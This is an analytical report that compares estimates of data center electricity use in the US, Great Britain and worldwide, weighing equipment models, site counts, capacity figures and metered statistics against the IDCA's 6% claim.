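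The IDCA's estimate of 256 TWh is 22 TWh higher than Smith and colleagues' 234 TWh. The IDCA attributes the difference to small server rooms, but Berkeley Lab's total already includes them. In 2023, hyperscale and colocation sites accounted for almost 80% of the electricity that servers used, and companies' own data centers for nearly 10%. That leaves about 10 TWh for servers in small rooms and telecoms facilities, or perhaps 20 TWh with cooling and power losses, assuming a PUE of 2. To explain the difference, small rooms would have to use about twice as much electricity as in Berkeley Lab's model. That is possible, since no one has counted them, but the estimates' different dates could account for the difference on their own.

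Berkeley Lab leaves cryptocurrency mining out of the totals above because miners use specialised machines that don't appear in the server shipment data. The EIA identified 137 US mining sites and estimated that mining used about 70 TWh in 2023, assuming the machines ran at 80% of capacity. Adding this to Smith and colleagues' 234 TWh gives 304 TWh, or 7.2% of US electricity, which is well above the IDCA's figure.

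It is unclear whether the IDCA counts mining. If it does, and mining still uses about 70 TWh, its figure for all other data centers would be 186 TWh, close to the total derived from the EIA's model and a fifth below Berkeley Lab's.

Dan McCarthy of Canary Media reports that the Energy Institute, a professional body for people who work in energy, puts US data centers at nearly 313 TWh in 2025, or 7.5% of US electricity. Mining might also help explain why this estimate is higher than the IDCA's, since it is close to Smith and colleagues' total with mining added, but the similarity could be a coincidence.

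The IDCA and Berkeley Lab estimates may not be independent either. The IDCA draws on US government figures, so the 2024 Berkeley Lab report was an obvious source. In it, Shehabi and colleagues projected growth of 13% to 27% a year after 2023, which gives 225 to 284 TWh for 2025. The IDCA's 256 TWh is near the middle of that range. The IDCA could have reached its figure by extending the older estimate, but not by using the 2026 update, which appeared a month after the IDCA's report.

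### The limits of sales data

Shipment figures are themselves estimates. Analysts often know how much a chip maker earned but not how many chips it sold, so they divide revenue by an assumed average price. The custom AI chips that Google, Amazon and Meta design for their own use are especially hard to count, because the companies rarely disclose how many they install. These chips made up 27% of the roughly seven million AI chips that Smith and colleagues count for 2024. IDC gives the same figure for these chips in the US as for the whole world, and Smith and colleagues use it because they have nothing better. If any of the chips went to data centers abroad, the US total is too high.

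Assumptions about how companies use the equipment matter at least as much. Some experts whom Smith and colleagues consulted thought AI servers might idle at 50% of their rated power, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the original assumption of 20%. Raising both idle power and inference utilisation from 20% to 30% increases the estimate for 2030 by about a fifth. The lifetime of AI chips is also disputed, with reports of some wearing out in one to three years and others still working after eight.

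Past revisions give a rough idea of how large the errors can be. In 2016, Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centers had used 70 TWh in 2014. Its current figure for that year is 58 TWh, which is 17% lower. Part of the reduction came from a few very powerful servers. The researchers had assumed that the power of each would grow by 7% a year, reaching 20 kilowatts by 2020, but they now assume 10 kilowatts. An error of 17% in either direction would put the 2025 total between 194 and 274 TWh, or 4.6% to 6.5% of US electricity, a range that includes the IDCA's 6%.

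Equipment models estimate growth in electricity use more reliably than they estimate the total. If researchers assume equipment lifetimes that are 10% too long in every year, each annual total is too high by a similar proportion, and the growth rate hardly changes. The models can also show which equipment caused the growth, whereas a building's electricity meter records only total use.

To establish how much electricity data centers use in total, researchers would need to compare a model with metered electricity use across the country, and no one has done this for the US. Very few companies publish how much their data centers use. Only nine of the 50 data centers in an EIA pilot survey, reported in 2021, replied, according to the Congressional Research Service. The EIA is now planning a larger survey.

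## US estimates from individual sites, and the planned federal survey

Estimates from individual sites start with a list of buildings and their capacities, so errors in server sales data don't affect them. They are therefore a useful check on Berkeley Lab's estimate, although neither method uses meter readings.

### The Harvard-led study of hyperscale sites

A Harvard-led team's site count, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, covers 403 hyperscale data centers from May 2024 to April 2025. In the study's June preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) estimated that these sites used about 82 TWh (range 68 to 99 TWh), or 1.8% of US electricity.

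The researchers got their list of sites from Baxtel, a company that sells information about data centers and employs one of the study's authors. They used imagery mainly to check the list, although Edwards (2026) says in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* that they identified the sites with satellite imagery. Baxtel listed 675 hyperscale sites and gave a power capacity for 397. The researchers matched each address to a map of building outlines, measured the building, and looked at aerial photographs for signs of a data center, such as large uniform halls and electrical equipment. They kept the 403 sites whose floor area they could determine. Six of these had no capacity figure, so the researchers estimated one from floor area, climate and grid region. Leaving out those six lowers the total by 1%.

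Guidi and colleagues define "hyperscale" more loosely than the industry's 100 MW rule of thumb. They include sites in the tens of megawatts if the building has the large modular design typical of hyperscale sites. The operator must also be a major cloud or internet company, or a colocation company that serves such companies. The sites' average capacity is 39.9 MW, and some may be single buildings on a larger campus. Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites, far more than any other state.

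Together the sites have a capacity of about 16.1 GW. At constant full power they would use 141 TWh a year. The researchers had no data on how much power the sites actually drew, so they calculated annual use with four different load factors.

| Load factor | What it represents | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | Conventional servers, in buildings sized for the servers' rated maximum power | 68 TWh |
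| 58% (central case) | Conventional servers, in buildings sized for their measured maximum power | 82 TWh |
| 66.3% | The average power of the servers alone, applied to the whole building | 93 TWh |
| 70% | Sites used heavily for training AI | 99 TWh |

The 66.3% comes from Berkeley Lab's values for hyperscale servers. Guidi and colleagues treat these servers as working at full power for 48.8% of the time and drawing 34.2% of full power for the rest:

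0.488 × 1 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663

A server's load factor is its average power divided by its maximum power. A building's capacity is larger than its servers normally need, because engineers size the electrical supply for the hottest weather, add a safety margin and leave room for more equipment. The building's load factor is therefore lower than the servers', by 9 to 18 percentage points according to modelling by Alex Newkirk that Guidi and colleagues cite.

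*Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), an earlier draft of the study covering the same 403 sites, put the share at "at least 2.10%". Reducing the load factor from 66.3% to 58% lowers 2.10% to 1.84%, so this change alone could explain the drop to 1.8%. The researchers also removed the words "at least". They argue that the missing sites make their total too low, but the load factor could make it too high, so the total is not a firm minimum.

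The 58% is not a measurement. To check it, Guidi and colleagues combined the average power of servers with typical PUEs for each region's climate, and got 59%. They assumed a multiplier of 1.3 for safety margins and spare capacity, however, and a multiplier of 1.2 would give 64%. Smith and colleagues' lower rough average of 50% would put the 403 sites at about 70 TWh.

The study is also not fully independent of Berkeley Lab. Newkirk co-wrote Smith and colleagues' 2026 update, and his modelling uses Berkeley Lab's values. A mistake about how heavily servers are used could therefore affect both estimates. The study's evidence on the number and size of the buildings is independent.

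The study's published share of 1.8% looks slightly low for its total of 82 TWh. That share implies that the US used about 4,500 TWh of electricity, but the EIA's figure for 2025 was 4,195 TWh, and the study covers an earlier period. Dividing 82 TWh by the EIA's figure gives a share of about 2%.

About 54% of the sites' electricity came from fossil fuels, assuming that each site drew on the same mix of power plants as the rest of its grid region. Edwards reports emissions of 25.7 million tonnes of CO2, but the June preprint gave about 45 million for the same electricity. The lower figure fits the fuel mix better, because 82 TWh with 15% from coal at about 1,000 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and 38% from gas at a little over 400 would produce roughly 25 million tonnes. Some of the regional emission rates in the preprint are labeled "combustion" rates, so the researchers may have applied rates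 for fuel-burning plants to all the electricity and corrected this before publication. The change doesn't affect the electricity estimate.

### What other data centers would have to use

The study's 1.8% and the IDCA's 6% cover different sets of data centers and different periods. Kobie (2026), in *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark*, points out that the study's 403 sites are a small part of an industry with around 5,000 US data centers. The study period also ended about a year before the IDCA's report. In a statement quoted by Edwards, Guidi said electricity use could already be "substantially larger" in 2026 because companies have since built new sites and expanded existing ones.

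For the IDCA's figure of 256 TWh to be right, data centers outside the study's estimate must have used 174 TWh. These include 272 hyperscale sites that Baxtel listed but the researchers could not measure. If those sites are the same size on average as the measured ones, they used about 55 TWh. Guidi and colleagues instead compare their total with an IEA estimate that US data centers used about 200 TWh in 2024, including roughly 120 TWh at hyperscale sites. This would leave 38 TWh for the unmeasured hyperscale sites and 80 TWh for all other data centers.

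| | TWh a year |
|---|---|
| The 403 sites in the study | 82 |
| Other hyperscale sites | 38 to 55 |
| All other data centers, 2024 | 80 |
| Growth needed by early 2026 | 39 to 56 |
| IDCA total | 256 |

The fourth row shows growth of 18% to 28% over 14 to 18 months, or 12% to 24% a year. Smith and colleagues' growth rates of 14% for 2024 and 22% for 2025 are both in that range, so a share of 6% in early 2026 is plausible.

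A 6 percent share would not have been plausible during the study period. Six percent of US electricity was then about 246 TWh, so data centers outside the study would have had to use 164 TWh. The IEA's total for 2024 leaves only 118 TWh for them.

The 80 TWh for other data centers is the weak point of this calculation. It comes from the IEA, whose model resembles Berkeley Lab's, and the Harvard-led study did not test that figure. If these data centers used only 50 TWh, total use would have had to grow by half in less than 18 months to reach the IDCA's figure.

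Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* uses a list of about 6,700 data centers worldwide from the research company BloombergNEF, and estimates that US data centers used 247 TWh in 2025. That is 5.9% of US electricity, slightly above Smith and colleagues' estimate for the same year and close to the IDCA's share.

The Harvard-led team's earlier paper, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), took a wider count of 2,132 data centers. According to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *AI’s emissions are about to skyrocket even further*, these were 78% of all US facilities and emitted 105 million tonnes of CO2 in the year to August 2024. If the researchers used emission rates similar to those in their June 2026 preprint, those emissions correspond to about 193 TWh of electricity, close to Smith and colleagues'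 2024 total of 192 TWh. The match is encouraging, but it depends on a guess about the emission rates, and the count leaves out about a fifth of the facilities.

### Gigawatts from market analysts

Market analysts publish much larger figures than any of these. US data centers drew 64.4 GW from the grid in 2025, 25% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). The figures come from 451 Research, part of S&P Global, and include cryptocurrency mining. For 2026, 451 Research forecasts 16.6 GW in Virginia and 13.5 GW in Texas.

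S&P Global reports 64.4 GW of "grid power supplied" to data centers, which sounds like average draw, but the article doesn't define the term. A constant draw of 64.4 GW would be 564 TWh a year, or 13.4% of US electricity. That is more than twice the IDCA's figure, and cryptocurrency mining uses too little electricity to explain the difference.

The growth rate is a further reason to doubt that reading. A 25% increase to 64.4 GW adds 12.9 GW, or 113 TWh over a year at constant draw. Data centers would then have taken nearly all of the 116 TWh increase in total US generation in 2025, whereas the IEA attributes half of the growth in demand to them.

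The figures make sense as capacity, or as the highest demand data centers could place on the grid. The EIA estimated that cryptocurrency mining used 70 TWh in 2023, at 80% of capacity, which implies about 10 GW of mining sites. Subtracting those 10 GW leaves 54.4 GW for other data centers. Smith and colleagues' estimate of 234 TWh for 2025 then implies a load factor of 49%, close to the 50% they suggest for interconnection capacity. Mining may have grown since 2023, so the close match is partly luck.

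The distinction matters most in individual states. Guidi and colleagues cite data showing that Texas used about 475 TWh of electricity a year. If data centers there drew 13.5 GW all the time, they would use 118 TWh, or a quarter of the state's total. At a load factor of 49%, they would use 58 TWh, or 12%. The true share could be somewhat higher, since mining sites tend to run closer to full capacity. In Virginia, data centers drawing a constant 16.6 GW would use 145 TWh a year. Virginia uses less electricity than Florida, which uses 248 TWh, so this would be well over half of Virginia's total.

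Capacity is still the right measure for some purposes. A grid company that has promised a site 100 MW must be able to deliver it, even if the site normally draws 50 MW.

### Why the US has no measured total

Electricity meters already record what most data centers take from the grid, but no one adds up the readings nationally. US utilities report sales to the EIA by broad sector, such as residential, commercial and industrial, which doesn't separate data centers from shopping malls. Contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential, and local officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The US has no national equivalent of the meter matching that statisticians do in Britain.

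The EIA could ask the operators instead. It already has the legal power to make them answer, according to a March 2026 letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The letter cites a 1974 law that lets the agency require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

The EIA had already tried compulsory reporting in early 2024, when it ordered cryptocurrency miners to answer a survey about their electricity use. Emergency clearance allowed it to skip the usual public comment period. A Texas industry group and the mining company Riot Platforms sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey. The EIA then dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was about procedure and did not establish that the agency lacks the power to collect such data.

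The EIA began surveying data centers with three voluntary pilot studies, announced on 25 March 2026 and covering 196 companies (EIA 2026). It used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. Each participating company had to report on only one data center. The questions covered electricity consumption, energy sources, servers, cooling and site characteristics.

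Warren and Hawley's letter, sent the same day, asked for a mandatory annual survey. Warren's office objected that the pilots were voluntary and covered only a fraction of the country's data centers. The EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied by letter on 9 April (EIA 2026). He argued that pilots were the cheapest way to learn which questions would produce good data, and promised a second round in at least three more states. He also wrote that the agency "currently plan[s] to develop a mandatory survey(s)" afterwards, with public notice and comment. Warren's office announced that the senators had "secured" mandatory reporting, which was premature because the EIA had only stated a plan and had not yet required anyone to report.

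The pilots could not have produced a national total even if every company had cooperated fully, because they covered only selected sites in a few states and the EIA gave each respondent only some of the questions. Abbey noted that the results would not be official statistics. The pilots are mainly useful for showing whether operators can and will answer. If the 196 companies responded at the rate of the pilot reported in 2021, nine in 50, about 35 would answer.

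The EIA expected to complete both rounds by 30 September. At the end of November, Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results.

### The proposed annual survey

On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872, in the Federal Register. The agency says no existing source comprehensively measures the energy that data centers use. The survey would cover data centers whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House budget office. The EIA plans to run the first survey in 2027 and collect data for 2026.

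In the planned federal survey, a facility can be a whole building or a clearly defined part of one, together with its cooling and backup power, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts. The definition would include a large server hall inside an office building, which a list of dedicated data centers could miss.

The EIA expects 1,400 respondents, each filing once a year. Voltgrid News calculates that each response would take about 8.7 hours. The number of respondents is low for an industry with around 5,000 data centers, but many of those may fall below 1 MW, and treating a campus as one facility reduces the count further. The EIA may also intend to survey a sample, or to let a company report several sites together. Using a sample would matter for accuracy, because a sample needs statistical weights to produce a national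 total.

If the operators answer, the survey would provide reported electricity use from a large part of the industry, which equipment models and site counts lack. The EIA could compare that use with the capacity of the same sites to calculate actual load factors. In the Harvard-led study, changing the load factor alone moves the estimate from 68 to 99 TWh. The pilots also asked about electricity that data centers generate on site. If the EIA keeps that question, the survey would include power from gas turbines that utility meters don't record.

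The 1 MW threshold would exclude almost all of the small server rooms that the IDCA uses to explain its higher figures. One megawatt can power about 1,700 of the 600-watt servers in Berkeley Lab's model, far more than most small companies own. A survey total below the IDCA's would not prove the IDCA wrong, because the EIA would still have to add an estimate for small rooms, and the only detailed estimate of their use comes from an equipment model. It is also unclear whether cryptocurrency mines would count as data centers.

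Smith and colleagues expect data centers' use to grow by 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh, or roughly 7% of US electricity. So a survey result of 7% for the whole of 2026 would be consistent with a share of 6% at the start of the year.

Voltgrid News also points out that the notice does not state whether companies would have to respond. If responses are voluntary, the survey could fail in the same way as the 2021 pilot. The EIA would publish only combined figures, under a law that protects confidential statistical information. This may encourage honest answers, but outside researchers could not use the results to correct estimates for individual sites.

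In late October Eugene Vindman, a Democratic representative from Virginia, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act. It would require the EIA to publish information about existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them and how much energy and water they use (Edwards 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). Companies that failed to report or gave misleading answers could be fined up to $1 million a day.

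A separate bill, which Congress passed on 1 December, could lead to a figure based on utility records. According to 商傳媒, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, the annual report in which utilities give their electricity sales. Utilities could take the figures from their customers' meters without needing data centers to cooperate. But the figures would miss most on-site generation, and utilities would first have to identify which customers are data centers.

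## Meter readings in Great Britain

On 30 June 2026 the UK's energy department published estimates of data center electricity use in Great Britain for 2020 to 2024, made by adding up meter readings from known data centers. US utilities may one day supply a similar total through Form 861. The British sites took 4.5 TWh from the grid in 2024, according to Shah. That is 1.8% of the 249.2 TWh that all customers took, which the department rounds to 2%. It equals a constant draw of 0.51 GW. The IDCA's UK figure is nearly four times as large, at 2.0 GW, or 17.5 TWh a year.

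### Matching sites to meters

The department already holds consumption data for individual meters, which it uses for its regional electricity statistics. To identify which meters belonged to data centers, the statisticians started with a list of colocation sites kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They checked and extended this list using operators' websites and trade directories, including Baxtel, the source of the Harvard-led study's list of US sites. They also investigated unlisted sites when a meter's address and heavy consumption suggested a data center.

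This identified 259 data centers operating by 2024. The statisticians then tried to match the sites to meters by hand and succeeded for 242.

For its other statistics on business energy use, the department matches addresses with an algorithm and uses a tax register of non-domestic buildings to identify data centers. That method gave 2.6 TWh for data centers in England and Wales in 2023. Matching by hand gave 4.1 TWh, or 58% more, from the same meter readings.

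Data center addresses are unusually hard to match to meters. A campus with several entrances may have a different address in each source. Many addresses have no building number, so they have to be matched by the name of the building or its operator, and the name on the meter may be out of date. Because there are so few data centers and some are very large, an algorithm that misses a handful can produce a badly wrong total.

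Shah gives the same 4.1 TWh for Great Britain as for England and Wales, so Scotland's data centers apparently used very little in 2023.

### Slough and west London

London and the South East account for 77% of the metered electricity. Within them, most of it goes to a few places.

| Area | Data center use in 2024, TWh | Share of the area's grid electricity | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slough | 1.3 | 65% | doubled |
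| Hillingdon | 0.5 | 28% | up fivefold |
| Tower Hamlets | 0.4 | 18% | down 5% |
| All of the South East | 1.8 | 5% | up 57% |
| All of London | 1.7 | 5% | up 46% |
| Rest of Great Britain | 1.0 | about 0.6% | up 15% |

The first three rows cover places within the two regions below them. Slough is in the South East, and the other two are London boroughs. The 0.6% is calculated from Shah's other figures.

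Slough, a town just west of London, used about 2.0 TWh of grid electricity in 2024. Everything there apart from data centers, including homes, shops and factories, used about 0.7 TWh.

Data centers' electricity use in Great Britain rose by 41% between 2020 and 2024, or about 9% a year. Slough and neighbouring Hillingdon accounted for 1.1 TWh of the 1.3 TWh increase. New data centers were a key reason for the growth in Slough. In Hillingdon, most of the growth came from sites that were already open in 2020 and later used far more electricity, which fits the slow build-up in demand that NESO describes.

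The local figures also make it possible to check a claim in City AM's *Britain's data centres are eating the grid*, which repeats the IDCA's 6%. City AM says London's data centers use 69% more electricity than the capital's 3.49 million homes combined. If the data centers used 1.7 TWh, each home would have used about 290 kWh in a year on average, but a typical British home uses about 2,700 kWh. At that level of home use, the claim would be right only if London's data centers used about 16 TWh a year, nearly half of all the grid electricity used in the city.

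### How much could the meters miss?

Shah gives two reasons the total could be too low. The list probably omits some data centers, most likely small ones, and the statisticians found no meters for 17 of the listed sites. Shah expects both effects to be minor. If the 17 sites used as much electricity as the average matched site, they would add 0.3 TWh.

The total could also be slightly too high, because some data centers share a building and a meter with offices. Shah expects few such cases and thinks the data center would use most of the electricity in each.

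The statistics deliberately exclude enterprise data centers, which is a larger omission. The department labels the figures "official statistics in development" because they are less certain than its usual ones.

Comparing the 4.5 TWh total with capacity raises a more serious doubt about it. The government published its first estimate of British data center capacity in March 2025, in answer to a parliamentary question, and later published the method in *Estimate of Data Centre Capacity* (2025). The August 2025 edition of the briefing by Clark and colleagues gives a capacity of about 1.6 GW for 2024. Running constantly at full power, that capacity would use 14.0 TWh a year, so 4.5 TWh implies a load factor of 32%. At 50%, Smith and colleagues' rough average for the US, it would use 7.0 TWh.

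So either British data centers use much less of their capacity than American ones, or the meter readings leave out about a third of the electricity. In the second case, the statisticians would have missed 2.5 TWh, about as much as 130 average sites use. A few very large sites could also account for the missing electricity, but that is less likely because the statisticians searched the meter data for heavy users.

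*Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) also concludes that much of Britain's current data center capacity is unused. It quotes an estimate by the property firm CBRE that data centers in the London market could supply 1,103.5 MW to servers at the start of 2025. The metered 3.0 TWh for London and Slough is an average draw of 340 MW, or 31% of CBRE's capacity if its London market includes Slough, as property firms' definitions usually do. CBRE counts only power for servers, while the metered total includes cooling and power losses. Excluding these, at an assumed PUE of 1.4, lowers the ratio to 22%.

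These ratios use the same meter readings, so they don't settle the question. But the low load factor isn't unique to the government's capacity estimate, and the growth in Hillingdon shows that a site can be open for years before it uses much power.

### NESO's higher estimate

NESO estimated that data centers in Great Britain used 7.6 TWh of electricity in 2023, but their metered use that year was 4.1 TWh. NESO calculated its estimate by multiplying data center capacity by an assumed utilisation (load factor).

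If the capacity was 2.4 GW, NESO's estimate implies:

7.6 TWh ÷ (2.4 GW × 8.76) = 36%

The result depends heavily on the capacity, and published figures for capacity vary. The next table shows the load factor that each estimate of electricity use implies at three capacities.

| Capacity | Use at constant full power | Load factor implied by 4.5 TWh (metered, 2024) | Load factor implied by 7.6 TWh (NESO, 2023) |
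|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 GW | 14.0 TWh | 32% | 54% |
| 2.0 GW | 17.5 TWh | 26% | 43% |
| 2.4 GW | 21.0 TWh | 21% | 36% |

A load factor of 36% is already modest, and the meter readings suggest that even this is too high for 2.4 GW of capacity. NESO may also have counted too much capacity, or included sites that had barely begun operating.

Some of the difference could come from what each body counts. A bank's own data center in a separate building would seem to count toward NESO's total but not Shah's. To explain the whole difference, such sites would have to use 3.5 TWh, almost as much as all the metered sites combined.

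The metered total is a better estimate for the sites it covers than capacity multiplied by an assumption, because meters record actual use. NESO told the parliamentary committee that newer information on utilisation could lower its forecast of annual demand even if capacity turns out higher. It linked this to data centers using energy more flexibly, not to the meter readings.

### Where the 2.5% came from

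The most widely quoted British figure is that data centers use 2.5% of the UK's electricity. It dates back at least to March 2022, when Joe Andrews, an analyst at National Grid's Electricity System Operator (NESO's predecessor), wrote in a short paper that the country's 400 to 600 known commercial data centers used that share. Andrews cited no source for the percentage.

The same paper put data center use at 3.6 TWh in 2020, which doesn't match the 2.5% figure. British electricity demand is about 290 TWh, according to NESO's *Bold and sustained action on clean energy “imperative” now and beyond 2030* (2025), so 3.6 TWh is only 1.2% of demand, and 2.5% would be about 7.3 TWh. The 3.6 TWh estimate was fairly close to the metered total for 2020, about 3.2 TWh, but politicians and journalists went on to repeat the percentage.

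In January 2025 an energy minister, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, told the House of Lords that NESO had estimated the share at around 2.5%, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. When asked for the amount, he gave NESO's estimate of 7 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2025. That is 2.4% of 290 TWh, so by then the two estimates agreed.

Ministers have since given inconsistent figures. In April 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that data centers used about 4% of UK electricity, citing "recent estimates from 2022", according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about carbon emissions caused by AI data centres* (2025). In a Lords debate that July, a minister returned to 2.5% but called it a share of "total energy consumption", which would be a much larger amount because total energy also includes petrol, diesel and the gas that heats most British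 homes.

The August 2025 briefing by Clark and colleagues cites Hunt's answer as the source of the 2.5% figure. It also gives a NESO figure of 5 TWh for current use, which would be about 1.7%. The November 2026 edition still gives 2.5%, nearly five months after the department published the metered total.

Other estimates are lower. NESO estimated about 2% in July 2025, according to WiredGov's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?* Energy UK, the trade association for energy companies, gives 1% to 2% for Great Britain in its *response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026).

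Most of these figures probably come from successive NESO estimates, so their rough agreement is weak evidence. The 2.5% figure is not a second measurement, so it neither independently confirms nor contradicts the metered share.

### Did the IDCA count capacity as consumption?

The simplest explanation for the IDCA's 2.0 GW is still that it started as a capacity figure. The 2 GW from Clark and colleagues and several other estimates of UK capacity are close to it. The government's draft policy statement on data centers, which Alexander quotes, counts around 220 sites with about 2 GW. Alexander's own list has 154 sites with more than 2.1 GW of computing load, excluding cooling. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* uses 1.8 GW for existing capacity.

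The IDCA can't have copied the government's draft or the latest library briefing, because both came out months after its May 2026 report. But capacity was already rising from 1.6 GW in 2024 towards 2 GW, and the IDCA could have got a similar figure from the developers and operators among its sources.

Suppose that the 2.0 GW is capacity and that the 32% load factor from 2024 still applies:

2.0 GW × 32% × 8.76 = 5.6 TWh

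This is 1.9% of the roughly 300 TWh that the IDCA seems to have used as the national total. A single correction therefore lowers the IDCA's estimate from 5.8% to about the share the energy department found.

The IDCA may instead have started from a percentage. In 2022 Andrews forecast that data centers would use just under 6% of UK electricity by 2030. If someone had repeated that forecast as a current share, applying it to 300 TWh would also have given about 2.0 GW. Nothing links the IDCA to this forecast, and the number of separate capacity estimates near 2 GW makes capacity the more likely source.

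Both explanations are inferences. The IDCA has not publicly explained how it arrived at the UK figure, and it is not known to have responded to the British statistics. It released a new study on 15 July, two weeks after the statistics came out, but Storrow's account of that study focuses on worldwide growth and possible barriers to development in countries such as the US.

### Could other differences explain the gap?

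The IDCA and the energy department didn't measure the same thing, so some difference is to be expected. The gap is 13.0 TWh.

Shah divides by 249.2 TWh, the smallest national total in common use, which narrows the gap in percentages. The metered 4.5 TWh would be 1.6% of NESO's 290 TWh and 1.4% of the UK's total demand in 2025. It would be 5.8% only if the national total were 78 TWh.

Growth since 2024 can explain some of the gap. The IDCA's figure describes early 2026, at most two years after the period the meters cover. At the 9% a year that the meters recorded, use would have risen to about 5.4 TWh. Even at 17% a year, the IEA's estimate of worldwide growth in 2025 as quoted by Capacity, use would have risen by only 37% over two years. To reach 17.5 TWh, it would have had to double each year.

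The IDCA's UK figure includes Northern Ireland, but the British statistics don't. Northern Ireland shares an electricity system with the Republic of Ireland and has just under 3% of the UK's population. Allowing 5% for Northern Ireland adds 0.2 TWh. If it uses electricity in proportion to its population, its homes and businesses use about 8 TWh a year, so its data centers couldn't account for the gap even if they used all of it.

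Grid meters also don't record electricity that data centers generate themselves. Capacity, citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 UK data centers plan to burn gas for power, but these plans did not affect consumption in 2024. Most existing generators are for emergencies, and one that runs for 50 hours a year is on 0.6% of the time. An allowance of 10% for on-site generation is therefore high.

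A further 10% can cover sites that the statisticians didn't list or couldn't match. They consulted several trade directories and found 259 data centers, and the government's latest count is lower. Both counts are well below Andrews's figure of up to 600 commercial data centers, which would require a larger allowance.

Enterprise data centers and small server rooms are the most important omission and the hardest to estimate. In Shehabi and colleagues' model, their US servers used roughly 20 TWh in 2023, or 40 TWh with cooling and power losses at a PUE of 2. The UK economy is about an eighth the size of the US economy, so the same use relative to output would be 5 TWh, which is more than all the metered sites used.

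The table adds all these allowances to the metered total.

| | Added, TWh | Running total, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Metered total, 2024 | | 4.5 |
| Unlisted and unmatched sites (10%) | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| On-site generation (10%) | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Northern Ireland (5%) | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| Two years of growth at 17% a year | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Enterprise data centers and small server rooms | 5.0 | 12.8 |

The result is 5.1% of Shah's 249.2 TWh, but that total excludes Northern Ireland. The fairer comparison is with the IDCA's national total of about 300 TWh, which gives 4.3%. Even with every allowance set high, this estimate of data center use is 4.7 TWh below the IDCA's.

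Only enterprise data centers and small rooms could plausibly account for the rest of the gap, because nobody has measured them in Britain. To do so, they would need to use 9.7 TWh, nearly twice as much relative to the size of the economy as in the US model. The IDCA argues that small rooms explain its higher figures for the US and Germany, but it doesn't make that argument for the UK.

More realistic allowances give a much lower share. With growth of 9% a year and another 0.3 TWh for missing sites and Northern Ireland, commercial data centers would use about 5.7 TWh in early 2026. Enterprise data centers and small rooms might add as little as 1.6 TWh, if the ratio of their use to that of commercial sites is the same as in the US, or as much as 5 TWh, if the ratio of their use to the size of the economy is the same as in the US. The total would be 7.3 to 10.7 TWh, or 2.4% to 3.6% of UK electricity.

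So 2.5% may be a reasonable figure for *all* UK data centers today, although Andrews applied it only to commercial ones. Most of the uncertainty is about enterprise sites, whose electricity use may be falling. Industry contacts told Andrews that much of the new demand for commercial data centers came from organisations moving out of their own facilities. Some of the 41% rise in metered use may therefore be electricity that these organisations previously used in their own server rooms, which the statistics exclude. The department plans to add 2025 figures in its next update, due in 2027, but has not announced any plan to include enterprise data centers.

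## The world total and the figures for other countries

The IDCA's share looks about right for the US and much too high for the UK. Figures for other countries help show whether the UK is an exception. The world total is less useful for this because overestimates for some countries can offset underestimates for others.

### Three estimates of the world total

Data centers used 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Gartner estimates 447 TWh for 2025 and forecasts 565 TWh for 2026. The IDCA's figure of 67.7 GW equals 593 TWh a year if that power is drawn constantly.

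The IEA builds its total from equipment, much as Berkeley Lab does for the US. Gartner's total for 2025 consists of 288 TWh for servers and 159 TWh for cooling and other infrastructure. It probably also comes from an equipment model, although Gartner's announcement doesn't describe one. The IDCA's tally draws partly on the IEA's figures, so the two are not fully independent.

The IEA's and Gartner's totals are for calendar years, while the IDCA's figure is for early 2026. In the table, all three are adjusted to the start of 2026, assuming that each annual total equals the rate of use in the middle of its year and that the IEA's 17% growth continued.

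| | Total for 2025, TWh | Rate at the start of 2026, TWh a year | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDCA | | 593 | 17% |
| IEA | 485 | 525 | 17% |
| Gartner | 447 | 503 | 15.5% |

Matching the dates reduces the gap between the IDCA and the IEA from 22% to 13%, and the gap between the IDCA and Gartner from 33% to 18%. If the IDCA's figure describes April instead of January, the gaps are about 9% and 11%. So the IDCA's world total is only somewhat high.

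The three agree on recent growth. The 17% growth the IEA reports for 2025 amounts to about 70 TWh, and Smith and colleagues' estimates imply that the US accounted for 42 TWh of it. Forecasts differ more. Gartner expects 26% growth in 2026, while the IEA's central projection to 2030 averages about 14% a year.

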